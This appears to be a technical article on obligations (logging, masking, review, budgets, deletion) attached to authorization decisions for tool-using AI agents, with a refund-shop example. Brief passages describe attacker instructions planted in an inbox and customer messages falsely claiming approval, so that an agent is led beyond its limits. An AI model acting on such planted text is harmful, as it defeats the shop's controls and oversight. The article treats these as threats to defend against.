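# Obligations attached to authorization decisions for AI agents: audit, redaction, human review and limits

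## What an obligation on an authorization decision is

In computer security, authorization is the step that decides whether a request may proceed. An obligation is a task returned with that decision. For example, the software that lets a request through may also be required to write a log entry or blank out part of a record. Researchers proposed the idea in the 1980s, and a standards body formally defined it in the early 2000s. Obligations now matter for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out. An agent may read customer files and send money all day without a person reviewing each step.

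For example, an online shop might have a customer-service agent. When a customer complains about a broken coffee machine, the agent reads the customer's record and asks to refund 180 euros. Under the shop's rules, refunds up to 200 euros go through automatically, and a person must approve anything larger. All refunds come out of a daily budget of 1,000 euros.

### How a tool call gets its answer

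The agent cannot move money itself. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function outside the model. Here the function is `issue_refund`, and the call includes an order number and an amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) counts reads as well as writes among such calls, because both need permission even if their consequences differ. So the shop has two calls to authorize, one to read the record and one to issue the refund.

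Each call reaches the policy enforcement point (PEP) before it reaches the function. The PEP is typically the server that hosts the tools, or a gateway in front of them. It holds the call and sends a description of it to the policy decision point (PDP), which checks the description against the shop's policies and returns an authorization decision. The PEP then either runs the call or refuses it and returns an error to the agent.

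The two components are separate because a large organization enforces its policy in many places. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an industry standard for writing access policies, starts from the problem that configuring each place separately makes any policy change expensive and unreliable. With the rules in the decision point, the shop can lower its 200-euro limit in one place.

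The agent takes no part in the decision. Surapani and colleagues treat the planning model as a component whose proposals need checking, because the text behind a proposal may come from anywhere. For example, an inbox that the agent reads can contain an attacker's instructions. A valid credential is not enough to authorize the request either, because it shows that the request came from the shop's agent but not whether that agent may refund this order for this customer.

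Tool calls and authorization requests also use different vocabularies. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a call consists of a tool name and arguments. A decision point that follows AuthZEN, the OpenID Foundation's interface for authorization requests, requires a subject, an action, a resource and a context. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) defines a translation between the two, named COAZ ("Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN"). The tool's published definition includes a mapping, which the enforcement point fills in from the call's arguments and the access token that authorizes the call.

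Their worked example could be the shop's first call. An agent calls `get_customer` for customer cust-12345 while working on case-67890. The enforcement point turns this into a request whose subject is alice@example.com, the user the agent is working for. The action is `get_customer`, the resource is the customer, and the context holds the agent's identifier and the case number. Tulshibagwale and Olivier require at least one field of the subject to come from the token. This is important because the model writes the call's arguments and could put a false name in them. It is just as important that the mapping passes on the values the rules need. If the shop's mapping for `issue_refund` left out the amount, the 200-euro rule could not be applied.

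Under COAZ, the enforcement point must refuse the call if the decision is negative, the mapping fails or the decision point cannot be reached. This works only if some component on the path reads the mapping. Otherwise no AuthZEN check takes place, and the call is subject only to whatever other controls exist, such as the broad permissions in the token. The specification is also young. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced its approval as a working group draft in June 2026. At the end of July, *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) presented it as two new drafts: a general framework and a binding for MCP with a default mapping for every MCP method. Both still had to go through the foundation's formal stages.

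### Why yes or no is too little

Suppose the decision point could answer only yes or no. To deal with the coffee machine, the agent needs the customer's name, order and address, but not the card number in the same record. The decision point would have to either release the whole record, including the card number, or deny the request and stop the agent from doing its job.

The 180-euro refund is under the 200-euro limit, so the decision point approves it, and does the same for the next customer. After six such refunds the shop has paid out 1,080 euros and exceeded its daily budget, although each approval was correct under the 200-euro rule. The decision point can refuse the sixth refund only if it has a running total, which requires some component to set money aside each time a refund is approved.

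The shop could program all this into the tools. `issue_refund` could keep its own total, and `get_customer` could never return card numbers. For two tools and one agent, that is probably easier. It gets harder when the right treatment depends on which agent is calling, for example because the fraud team's agent needs the card number. Every tool must then contain its own copy of part of the policy, which is the scattered configuration that XACML was meant to replace. With an obligation, the choice stays in the policy and the enforcement point only has to carry it out.

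Sometimes a request should wait until a person approves it. In an example from the OpenID Foundation, an agent attempts a vendor payment above a threshold. A manager approves it through the company's usual process, the decision point evaluates the request again, and only then does the payment go out. A 250-euro refund in the shop is the same kind of case. A system may have a separate verdict for such cases, such as escalate, alongside allow and deny.

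### Obligations, advice and the refund decision

OASIS defines an obligation as an operation, specified in a policy, that the enforcement point should perform when it enforces the decision. More strictly, the enforcement point must perform this operation for the decision to be validly applied. XACML therefore requires the enforcement point to deny access if it cannot carry out the obligations attached to a permit decision.

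Like an obligation, advice is information that accompanies a decision, but the enforcement point may safely ignore it. For example, the shop's decision point might add a note that refunds take three working days to arrive, so that the agent can tell the customer. The same content can be an obligation or advice, since one policy may require a log entry that another only suggests. In a 2024 draft of XACML 4.0, OASIS merged both into a single element, the notice, with an attribute that marks whether it is an obligation.

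Discharging an obligation means carrying it out. A handler is the code that discharges one type of obligation, and an enforcement point needs a handler for every type it may receive. *On practical specification and enforcement of obligations* (2012) describes a prototype that works this way, *ExtXACML*, in which developers add a module to the system for each new type of obligation.

Here is a decision that allows the 180-euro refund with four obligations:

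```json
{
  "decision": true,
  "context": {
    "decision_id": "dec-7041",
    "obligations": [
      {"type": "log", "fields": ["agent", "order", "amount"]},
      {"type": "mask", "field": "result.card_number", "keep_last": 4},
      {"type": "reserve", "budget": "refunds-daily", "amount": 180, "currency": "EUR"},
      {"type": "retain", "items": ["request", "decision", "receipt"], "days": 365}
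    ]
  }
}
```

The first field, `decision`, is true, so the refund may run. In an AuthZEN response, `context` can hold any additional information; COAZ, for example, uses it to pass on the reason for a refusal. `decision_id` identifies this decision so that later records can refer to it. The list of obligations follows.

The `log` line requires an entry with the agent, the order and the amount. The payment provider returns a receipt that includes the customer's card number, and the `mask` line requires the handler to hide all but the last four digits before the receipt reaches the agent. The `reserve` line requires the handler to set aside 180 euros from the day's refund budget before the payment goes out. If the shop has already refunded 900 euros that day, only 100 are left, so the handler cannot reserve the 180. The `retain` line requires the shop's systems to keep the request, the decision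 and the receipt for 365 days. This is needed in addition to `log` because a routine clean-up might delete the log entry next month, and a customer can dispute a refund long after that.

These four tasks do not all happen at the same time. In OASIS's XACML data flow, the enforcement point fulfills the obligations before permitting access. That order works for `reserve` but not for `mask`, because there is no receipt to mask until the payment has gone through, or for `retain`, which continues for a year.

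Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2007), in *Obligations and Their Interaction with Programs*, offer a definition that copes with this. They model a policy as a function

P : States × Actions → Decisions × 2^Obligations

which takes the current state of the system and a requested action, and returns a decision together with a set of obligations (2^Obligations is the collection of all such sets, the empty one included). A run of the system is a sequence of states and actions, and each obligation corresponds to the set of runs that satisfy it. An obligation is then discharged at the first point from which every possible continuation satisfies it. It is violated once no possible continuation does.

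By this definition, `log` is discharged as soon as the entry exists. A standing rule that the agent must never see a full card number can be violated at any time, but it is never discharged while the system keeps running, because a leak could still happen later. `retain` has a deadline, so deleting the receipt in month three violates it, and keeping the receipt until the end of day 365 discharges it. A handler that reports `retain` as done on the day of the refund reports too early, because retention has only started.

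The shop defined the four type names and their parameters itself. XACML 3.0 has no standard definitions of obligations either, and OASIS notes that whoever writes the policies must agree on the meaning with whoever runs the enforcement point. COAZ's February 2026 draft requires the enforcement point to let the call proceed when `decision` is true, and does not describe how to handle obligations. Software that followed only that draft would pay out the 180 euros without carrying out any of the four obligations.

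### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to tie obligations to permissions goes back to Minsky and Lockman's *Ensuring Integrity by Adding Obligations to Privileges* (1985). Dougherty and colleagues quote Minsky and Lockman's phrase for this, "permissions with strings attached", and credit them with obligations that could require or forbid an action and could have deadlines.

The paper came up again in February 2002, when an OASIS committee was designing XACML. In *Obligations*, an email to the committee, Humenn (2002) recommended the paper's approach and summarized it as a triple of deed, deadline and sanction, in which somebody must do the deed by the deadline or the sanction follows. Humenn was arguing against a proposal to deny an otherwise permitted request whenever the enforcement point could not perform an obligation. The email's example was an obligation to delete a record after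 60 days, because nobody can know when the request is made whether that deletion will happen. The objection is a good one and applies to the `retain` line above, but the committee adopted the rule of denial anyway.

OASIS published the first version of XACML in February 2003. Its text credits a 1994 article by Sloman and a 2000 paper by Kudo and Hada, who wrote of "provisional actions", with the idea that a policy can specify actions that must happen. In XACML, obligations are part of the authorization decision, which consists of a value such as Permit or Deny and, optionally, a set of obligations and advice. Version 3.0 added advice, which a post on the XACML users' mailing list, *retrieving a list or query filter of resources* (2010), explains as a place for information that really is advisory.

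### Legal duties and prompt instructions

The word "obligation" comes from law, and obligations on authorization decisions resemble legal ones fairly closely. Dougherty and colleagues reviewed the 30 types of obligation in *Black's Law Dictionary*. They set aside moral and natural obligations, which they considered outside what computing can handle, and four types that describe only where an obligation comes from. They grouped the rest into 21 classes, and their model could support all but two of them.

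An obligation on an authorization decision differs from a legal duty in who owes it and what follows from a breach. A legal duty binds a person or a company, and the other side can often accept a breach because there is a remedy. In an example from the same paper, video rental stores set late fees in advance because they expected some customers to return tapes late, and they made money from the fees. The obligations in the refund decision bind software, which nobody can fine. If the law requires the shop to keep its receipts and the `retain` handler fails, the shop is in breach even if the decision contained the right obligation.

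Confusing obligations with prompts is the more practical danger. The shop could write "never repeat card numbers" into the model's standing instructions, but the model reads that sentence along with the customer's messages and the rest of its context, and may not comply. An obligation goes to the enforcement point, and its handler masks the number regardless of what the model has read. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make a related distinction for permissions, that information in an agent's context can inform a decision without itself granting authority. A customer's message that "the manager has already approved 500 euros" is information of this kind, as is a message that logging is switched off today.

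Developers can easily lose the distinction while building the system. An enforcement point might pass the list of obligations to the agent and count on the agent to write the log entry. The organization is then relying on the model to follow an instruction, even if that instruction is formatted as JSON.

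## Choosing between an obligation, a separate verdict and a change to the data

The designer of a control for an AI agent must first choose whether to make it an obligation, a separate verdict or a change to the data. For example, there are three ways to handle the card number on the payment provider's receipt. The decision point can allow the refund and attach a `mask` obligation, which the enforcement point carries out. It can return a separate verdict, such as escalate, which pauses everything until a person has reviewed it. Or the policy layer (the decision point and the code that runs with it) can mask the number itself and return the altered receipt. Any of these can keep the number from the agent, but they put the work in different places and fail in different ways.

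### An allow with obligations

Two architecture papers from 2026 return a verdict and a set of obligations as a pair. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, define a policy decision as

π(I, a, c, x, s) → {allow, deny, modify, approve} × Ω

The inputs are the objective behind the request (I), the actor and its authority (a), the tool or provider (c), the context (x) and the state of the system (s). Ω is the set of obligations, which may be empty. "Approve" means that somebody still has to approve the action before it runs. In one of the paper's example policies, work on confidential customer data must stay in one region and off external networks. The policy attaches two obligations to this work, full lineage records and encrypted storage, and requires human approval if the work has side effects.

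Pairing a verdict with obligations keeps the list of verdicts short. The refund decision has four obligations, and other calls might need any combination of them, including none. If every combination had its own verdict, the shop would need 16 kinds of allow.

However, the verdict alone no longer determines whether the call may run. Sharma and Shah therefore forbid the component that runs the work from silently discarding obligations. An adapter that translates a decision into another protocol must refuse the request if that protocol cannot express a mandatory constraint. The deciding side may not report that the work has happened, because only evidence from the running system can show that. AOS is a proposed architecture, and Sharma and Shah claim no benchmark results for it.

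Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, follow the pair through to an outcome. Their policy evaluation returns Allow, Deny or Approve together with an ordered list of obligations. A second function then turns the pair into a result:

- Executed, if the verdict is Allow and all obligations succeed
- Blocked, if the verdict is Deny
- PendingApproval, if the verdict is Approve
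- Failed, if the system cannot complete a mandatory obligation

Redaction is an obligation in UPA, even though it changes the data. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of an employee's contract. The policy allows the request and attaches two obligations, one for a plugin that redacts personal details and one for a scanner that redacts passwords and access keys. The plugins run in order, each on the previous one's output, before the text goes to the model.

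Each plugin also has a mode that detects sensitive data without changing it. A plugin in that mode can succeed and leave the card number in the text, so UPA reports success and transformation in separate fields. A shop that checked only the success field would not notice that somebody had set the masking plugin to detect.

An agent can misread the Failed outcome in a similar way. Raghav and colleagues let obligations run before, during or after the action. If `reserve` fails, no money has moved, but if `retain` fails, the customer already has the 180 euros. The outcome is Failed in both cases, so an agent that takes Failed to mean "the refund did not happen" may well pay it a second time.

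### Review as a verdict of its own

Human approval appears in both papers as the verdict "approve" and again among the examples of obligations, so the designers of these systems have not settled on one form for it.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats review as an obligation. An action runs only if the combined decision is permit and every obligation has been satisfied. This design usefully keeps review separate from authority. A manager's approval can satisfy the review requirement for a 250-euro refund, but it cannot give the agent access to an order it was not authorized to access.

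*Faramesh* (2026) uses a verdict instead. Its decision is always permit, defer or deny, and an action may run only on permit. Defer suspends the action until something else happens, such as a person approving it or the policy changing.

If every component works as designed, both systems hold back the 250-euro refund. They can behave differently when the enforcement point is older than the policy. Suppose the shop introduces review this month, but its gateway dates from last year. The gateway receives `decision: true` with a `review` obligation that it has no handler for. It refuses the refund if it follows XACML's rule, but pays it out if its developers followed only COAZ's February 2026 draft.

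With a separate verdict, the result depends on how somebody wrote one line of the gateway:

```python
if verdict != "deny":  run(call)   # an unfamiliar "escalate" pays out
if verdict == "allow": run(call)   # an unfamiliar "escalate" stops the refund
```

*Faramesh*'s rule amounts to the second line. AuthZEN's decision field can only be true or false, so review has to start as a denial that can lead into an approval process. An old gateway blocks the call, which is inconvenient but safe.

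Review also takes much longer than most obligations. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an asynchronous interruption. The runtime registers the pending action with a higher authority (a person, an agent with wider permissions or an external workflow), notifies it and suspends the agent until it answers. This requires something close to a workflow engine. A `log` handler can finish while the gateway holds the call open, but a handler that has to wait until the next morning for a manager will probably time out. For both reasons, a separate verdict is the better default for review. An obligation is reasonable where the same team controls every enforcement point and has checked that each one refuses obligations it has no handler for.

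### Changing the data in the policy layer

The *Agent Control Specification* (ACS), an open specification with working code that Microsoft launched in June 2026, has the policy layer itself alter data. The enforcement point is the host, the program that runs the agent. The host calls ACS at eight intervention points: at the start and end of a session, after user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and before the final output. Each time, it passes ACS a snapshot of everything the policy might need, such as the user's role, earlier tool calls and approvals. ACS evaluates the policy, returns a verdict and keeps no state between calls.

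At launch, Microsoft described four verdicts for the Agent Control Specification (ACS): allow, warn, deny and escalate. Redaction was an "effect" attached to a verdict, and the host applied it, so it functioned as an obligation. The version of ACS in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit replaces effects with a fifth verdict, transform, and the host receives data that ACS has already altered. The package documentation, *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, lists the removal of effects among the differences from the original.

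| Verdict | What the host must do | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| allow | Nothing further: it may proceed with the data as they are | A refund of 180 euros |
| warn | Record or show a warning if it proceeds | A customer's fifth refund this month |
| deny | Block the action | A refund on somebody else's order |
| escalate | Send the action to an approval system, or block it if there is none | A refund of 250 euros |
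| transform | Use the altered data in place of the original | A receipt with the card number masked |

Microsoft's overview of the toolkit version lists the change without giving a reason, but the new design has advantages. A host using effects could receive an allow and a redaction together, and if it read only the verdict, it would pass on the full card number. With transform, data that need redacting no longer arrive under the verdict allow. The masking also moves from the individual hosts, which may use Python, Node.js, .NET or Rust, to one shared core, where the same inputs always produce the same altered data. If an error occurs in that core, ACS returns deny and applies no transform, so the host never gets a half-masked receipt.

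The host must still use the altered copy. A host with the `!= "deny"` line above would ignore the transform and give the agent the original receipt. The host must also call ACS at the right moments. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* builds a host that runs one check before an email tool is called and another after. Without the check after the call, no receipt would be masked. The snapshot must also be complete, because a stateless policy engine cannot apply the daily budget if the day's earlier refunds are missing. ACS telemetry omits tool arguments by default, so the shop must keep its own log of the order number and amount that its `log` obligation requires.

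The eight intervention points make some obligations unnecessary. ACS evaluates the policy again after the refund, so the decision before the refund does not need to include an instruction to mask the receipt. A gateway that queries its decision point only once, before the call, must receive that instruction as an obligation.

A single verdict is also less flexible than a list of obligations. Suppose a 250-euro refund has a card number in its free-text note. Before the call runs, a manager must approve it and the card number must be masked, but none of the five verdicts means "escalate and transform". The policy could return transform first, and the host could then submit the altered call for a second evaluation that returns escalate. This works, but two obligations would be simpler. The verdicts also don't cover a duty that falls due later, such as next month.

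The choice also depends on who holds the data. ACS can run inside the host's process, so the receipt does not have to be sent elsewhere for masking. An AuthZEN decision point is often a separate service with no copy of the receipt. The shop could send it the receipt and get a masked version back, but then one more system would handle card numbers. In that case, the enforcement point should do the masking because it already has the receipt.

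### Before, during and after the action

The consequences of a control failing depend on when it runs. If it runs before the action, as `reserve` and review do, the enforcement point can respond to a failure by refusing the call before anything has happened.

Some controls apply while the action runs. Sharma and Shah's examples of obligations include a ban on external network access and a cap on token costs. If the agent breaks such a condition halfway through a job, the runtime can stop the rest, but it cannot retrieve data that have already been sent.

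Masking happens after the tool has run but before the agent sees the output, so if masking fails, how much the enforcement point can still prevent depends on the tool. If masking fails on a record from `get_customer`, the enforcement point can withhold the record, which protects the data as well as refusing the call would have. If masking fails on a receipt from `issue_refund`, withholding the receipt protects the card number but does not reverse the refund. The enforcement point should then tell the agent that the refund went through, so that the agent does not issue it again.

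A deletion duty, like `retain`, still applies after the call ends. Say the agent saves a copy of the customer's address in its case notes, and the shop's policy requires deletion after 30 days. If the deletion fails, the call has already finished and can't be refused.

A designer should therefore carry out as much of a control as possible before the action. For example, the `log` obligation can be split into two entries. The handler writes "about to refund 180 euros on this order" before the payment and adds the result afterwards. The enforcement point can make the payment wait for the first entry. If the second entry fails, the first still shows that someone needs to check what happened.

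Some research uses different terms for this distinction. *On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) calls a condition on the past or present a provision and keeps "obligation" for commitments about the future. By that definition `reserve` is a provision, although in XACML it would be an obligation. The paper also suggests an answer to Humenn's objection that nobody can know in advance whether a deletion will happen. A practical system would grant access when all provisions hold and the requester has accepted the obligations, and it can check that acceptance on the spot.

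### Which obligations software can enforce

There is a body of theory on what an enforcement point can guarantee. It starts with Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, who studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. In symbols, a set P of acceptable runs is a safety property if, for every run σ,

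σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ P

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run and τ is any continuation. The formula means that every bad run has a point after which no continuation can repair it. The monitor must halt the program before that point.

"No refund without a reservation" is a rule of this kind, because once a refund goes out without one, nothing later in the run can correct the violation. "Every refund eventually gets a log entry" is not such a rule, because a missing entry could always be written later, so there is never a point at which the monitor should step in. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

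A deadline makes an obligation such as "delete within 30 days" a safety property, because it has a definite moment of violation, but a monitor still cannot enforce it. Schneider recognized that a monitor cannot enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds because it cannot stop time from passing. It can enforce a limit measured in program steps, since it can halt the program before the limit runs out.

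Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, worked this into a general condition. They divide actions into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. Roughly, a monitor can enforce a rule only if the step that breaks it is always one that the monitor can prevent. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor can enforce this by blocking logins until enough time has passed.
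- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. The monitor cannot enforce this, because the violation comes with a tick of the clock.

The shop's daily refund budget is like the login rule, because the enforcement point can always refuse the next refund. Deletion after 30 days is like the delivery rule.

#### Duties that nobody can see

Deletion may also take place where the enforcement point cannot observe it. In an example from Hilty and colleagues, one government agency gives another a citizen's data on condition that the recipient deletes them within 90 days, but the first agency cannot see the second agency's disks. The paper describes three options for the provider: reserving the right to an audit, requiring the recipient to deliver evidence, or releasing the data only inside an environment that restricts their use, as digital rights management does.

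In the paper's audit scheme, the recipient agrees to a possible audit and a penalty before it gets access. After 90 days, the provider may ask an auditor to check for a violation. The auditor reports within a day, and a violation leads to the penalty. This is weaker than the original rule because it doesn't guarantee deletion, and the penalty is certain only if the provider audits every violation. With random audits, compliance depends on whether the threat of a penalty is enough to deter the recipient.

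The shop could use such an arrangement with a company that stores its chat transcripts, because a company can sign a contract and pay a penalty. The arrangement would not work for the shop's own deletion handler, which can do neither. If that handler fails, the best available response is to alert a person who can delete the data by hand.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI agent that may install software on a managed computer on condition that it notifies the company's chief information security officer. The middleware permits the installation and passes the obligation to the agent with the tool's result, so the notice depends on the model following an instruction. The middleware also registers the obligation with a deadline and triggers an escalation if the deadline passes without a notice. This is a sensible safeguard, but the software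 is already installed by then.

#### Enforcers that can act on their own

Later research found a way to enforce some deadlines after all, by giving the enforcer more power. In Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, an enforcer can suppress some actions, cause others and only observe the rest. It can also act just before a clock tick, without waiting for the system to do something. One of the rules they study comes from the right to erasure in European data protection law:

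□ ( deletion_request(c, d, u) → ◇[0,30] delete(c, d, u) )

The box means "always" and the diamond means "at some point within the next 30 days". Whenever user u asks for data d in category c to be deleted, the deletion must follow within that time. If the enforcer can cause `delete`, it waits for the system to delete the data and issues the command before the deadline if the system has not done so. The shop's case notes could work the same way, with the 30 days starting when the address is saved.

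*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) points out that an enforcer can cause an erasure only if the system gives it an interface for erasing specific items. The enforcer must also be fast enough. Hublet and colleagues require the time between two clock ticks to exceed the worst-case delays of the system and the enforcer plus two message delays between them. This requirement is easy to meet for a rule that counts in days. A more serious limitation is that their model assumes the system obeys the command. If the interface deletes the case note but not last night's backup, the enforcer will still treat the duty as fulfilled.

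A further risk is giving the enforcer too much power. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) discusses the rule that software may process personal data only with consent. Logically, an enforcer could satisfy this rule by recording consent every time the software processes something. The paper's tools therefore take a list of what the enforcer may cause or suppress, and check before the system starts whether the enforcer can enforce the rule with those powers alone. In the shop, the enforcer should be able to observe a manager's approval but never cause one, because otherwise it could comply with the review rule by inventing approvals.

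These tools come from research groups. Basin and colleagues report at most 10 milliseconds of added delay when they enforced six data protection requirements in web applications. However, *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) says that missing features and poor performance had held back adoption of proactive enforcers, and it presents a faster algorithm. A small business can get much of the benefit from a scheduled job that deletes old case notes, plus an alarm if the job fails.

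### Where five common controls belong

The choices below for the shop follow from these considerations and assume that its gateway refuses any call with an obligation or verdict it cannot handle.

| Control | Form | When it applies | If it fails | Can software guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Obligation | One entry before the action, one after | Refuse the call if the first entry fails; alert a person if the second does | Yes for the first entry, no for the second |
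| Masking | Changed data if the policy layer already holds them, otherwise an obligation | After the action, before the agent sees the result | Withhold the result; a payment still stands | Yes, for the fields that the masking code recognizes |
| Review | Separate verdict, or a denial where the interface has only yes and no | Before the action | The action does not run | Yes for the waiting, no for a prompt answer |
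| Limits | Plain allow or deny for the 200-euro rule, an obligation to reserve money for the daily budget | Before the action | Refuse the call | Yes, if every refund draws on the same budget record |
| Deletion after 30 days | Obligation with a deadline | Long after the action | Try again and alert a person; penalize an outside company under its contract | Only if the enforcer can trigger the deletion, and only for copies within its reach |

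## Writing obligations and combining those of several policies

Suppose the shop's managers want the agent to treat payment data with care, and somebody adds an obligation to the refund decision that reads "handle data carefully". No program can carry this out. The obligation does not specify which data it covers or what to do with them, so two programmers would write two different handlers, and neither could prove afterwards that theirs had worked. The `mask` obligation asks for something specific. In full, it could look like this:

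```json
{
  "type": "mask",
  "version": "1",
  "params": {"field": "result.card_number", "keep_last": 4},
  "when": {"decision": "permit", "moment": "before_storing_or_returning_result"},
  "on_failure": "withhold_result",
  "evidence": ["field", "digits_visible", "handler_version"]
}
```

The earlier refund decision included only the obligation's type and parameters. That is enough when one team writes both the policies and the gateway, because that team can build the other fields into the handler. When different teams write them, those fields must be in the obligation or in a published definition of its type.

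### The fields of an obligation

An obligation's type determines which handler the gateway runs and what the parameters may contain. According to a message in *Chronicle Attribute*, on the OASIS xacml-users mailing list, the enforcement point needs to know only which type identifiers it supports and which module processes each. OASIS requires software to compare these identifiers character by character, so the gateway will not run a handler for `mask` on an obligation of type `Mask`.

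The version matters when the meaning of a parameter changes. If version 1 of `mask` treated a missing `keep_last` as 4 and version 2 treated it as 0, an old gateway that ignored the version would show four digits that the policy's author meant to hide.

Parameters need an unambiguous format. Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, writes amounts of money as decimal strings such as "180.00" to avoid rounding errors in budgets. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, refunds of 0.10 and 0.20 euros add up to slightly more than 0.30, which would exceed a limit of 0.30. A policy can also calculate a parameter from the request, as when `reserve` copies the refund's amount. In XACML, if that calculation fails, the whole rule evaluates to Indeterminate (an error), so the gateway never receives a permit from that rule with the amount missing.

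The `when` field covers both a condition and a moment. XACML's condition is coarse, because its `FulfillOn` attribute ties each obligation to either permit or deny. Obligations on a denial are useful, since the shop may want a log of refused refunds to see whether somebody is trying to trick the agent. But an obligation on a rule applies to everything the rule permits. In *Issues Relating to Obligations*, a 2013 thread on the OASIS XACML mailing list, Steven Legg described a rule that let a group of users both read and update a resource. To get an alert for updates only, Legg would have had to split the rule in two. Another message on the list proposed giving each obligation its own condition, which is the better design.

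David Chadwick proposed on an OASIS mailing list in 2007 that an obligation should state whether the enforcement point carries it out before, with or after the user's action. In *XACML Obligations*, on the OASIS xacml-comment mailing list, a person who had used these words in an early draft called them confusing and explained that the draft did not use them to define an order in time. They are also too coarse for an agent. "After" would allow the gateway to mask the receipt once the agent had read it, so the example above names the moment more exactly.

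The failure field holds the fallback for this obligation. If `mask` fails, the gateway withholds the receipt, and if `reserve` failed, it would refuse the refund. A sequence of obligations also needs a failure rule of its own. Erik Rissanen proposed three modes in *Groups*, a 2008 email to the XACML committee. Judging by their names, Atomic means all or nothing, FailFast stops at the first failure, and ContinueOnFailure carries on with the rest.

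Some designers want a log entry but would allow the action without it. A participant in *Help on Condition*, a 2008 thread on the OASIS xacml-users mailing list, had this problem and concluded that an obligation was unsuitable. The closest fit in XACML 3.0 is advice.

The last field lists the evidence that the handler must produce. For `log` this could be the number of the log entry, and for `reserve` the number of the reservation, which somebody can look up in the budget. For `mask` it is the name of the field and the number of visible digits, but not the card number. Long-running obligations need evidence that can change over time. In *Towards a Full Support of Obligations In XACML*, El Kateb, ElRakaiby and colleagues track each obligation through states such as active, fulfilled and violated, with a separate state for one fulfilled after a violation. The shop would record this last state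 if it deleted an address on day 33 instead of day 30. They also add a field for who must act. The shop can leave it out because the gateway carries out all four obligations, but a hospital would need it for a nurse who must send a report after reading a patient's data.

### Two published vocabularies

The shop could save itself some work by using obligation types that others have already defined. Saha's protocol defines four. It is an individual Internet-Draft of August 2026, which means that one person submitted it to the body that develops Internet standards. It has no standing as a standard and expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Its types are:

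- `report_result`: the enforcement point must send exactly one report on what happened.
- `undo_available_until`: the action has a reversal window, and the enforcement point should keep what it needs to reverse the action until the window closes.
- `execute_within`: the permission is void after a deadline.
- `isolate`: the action must run inside an isolation boundary that meets a stated profile.

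In the draft's sample decision, an agent asks at 09:14:02 to transfer 40 euros. The permit includes `report_result` and an undo window that closes 15 minutes later.

None of the shop's four obligations is on this list. In AADP the decision point records decisions and reserves the budget itself, so the shop needs no obligation for either. Saha limits obligations to capabilities that the decision point cannot provide. Masking is one of these, but the draft has no type for it, so the shop would have to define its own with a vendor prefix, such as `x-shop.mask`.

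limecloud's *Agent Policy full documentation for LLMs* describes a draft standard, version 0.1.0, whose obligation types are mostly about data. Two of its six redaction and retention types require the software to transform sensitive content, `redact_before_display` and `redact_before_export`. `retain_until` and `delete_after` set how long data stay. `withhold_raw_payload` allows a record to refer to private data without containing them, and `keep_audit_shape` preserves identifiers, hashes and reason codes after the data themselves have gone.

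| Duty in the shop | AADP | Agent Policy 0.1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Report the result of a refund | `report_result` | None of the six types |
| Pay within two minutes or not at all | `execute_within` | None of the six types |
| Hide the card number from the agent | A vendor type such as `x-shop.mask` | `redact_before_display`, roughly |
| Keep the receipt for 365 days | A vendor type | `retain_until` |
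| Delete the address after 30 days | A vendor type | `delete_after` |
| Run a tool in isolation | `isolate` | `sandbox`, which appears only in an example |

The two drafts overlap very little, and they use different names where they do. For example, a gateway written for one would not recognize the other's request for isolation.

The entry for the card number includes the word "roughly" because the data goes to an agent rather than a screen. In limecloud, a redaction obligation has five fields: the class of data, the action (such as mask or hash), the kind of transformation, the reason, and the scope (such as a display, a log or a model call). A scope of "model call" would make the shop's meaning clear, but none of the five fields holds the number of digits that stay visible, so the shop would still need its own parameter for the last four.

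#### What a registry would add

Many Internet protocols have a registry, a public list of names and their definitions, so that programmers working separately can give the same name the same meaning. OASIS never created one for obligations, and its *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a committee draft of the successor to XACML, still defines no standard types for them.

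Saha's draft proposes a registry of obligation types. A new entry would need a name, a one-sentence description, a party that controls changes, and a reference to the full specification. It would also need two fields specific to obligations, the syntax of the value and the evidence of discharge. An expert would check that no existing type covers the new one and that an enforcement point can implement it without access to the decision point's internal state. The expert would also check that an enforcement point can produce the evidence and that a decision point can verify it.

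This template is a useful test of an obligation even for an organization that will never register one. "Handle data carefully" fails because it has no value syntax and no evidence. `reserve` would pass where the decision point can look up reservations. `mask` is borderline. The gateway can report that it masked `result.card_number`, but a decision point that never sees the receipt can check only that the report names the right field. Anyone who registered `mask` would have to add stronger evidence, such as an independent scan of what the agent received.

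### Which obligations reach the enforcement point

Even a well-written obligation may not be returned with the final decision, because large organizations have many policies and several may apply to the same call. XACML arranges them as a tree, with rules inside policies and policies inside policy sets. At each level, a combining algorithm turns several results into one. The deny-overrides algorithm returns a deny if any result is a deny, and permit-overrides returns a permit if any result is a permit.

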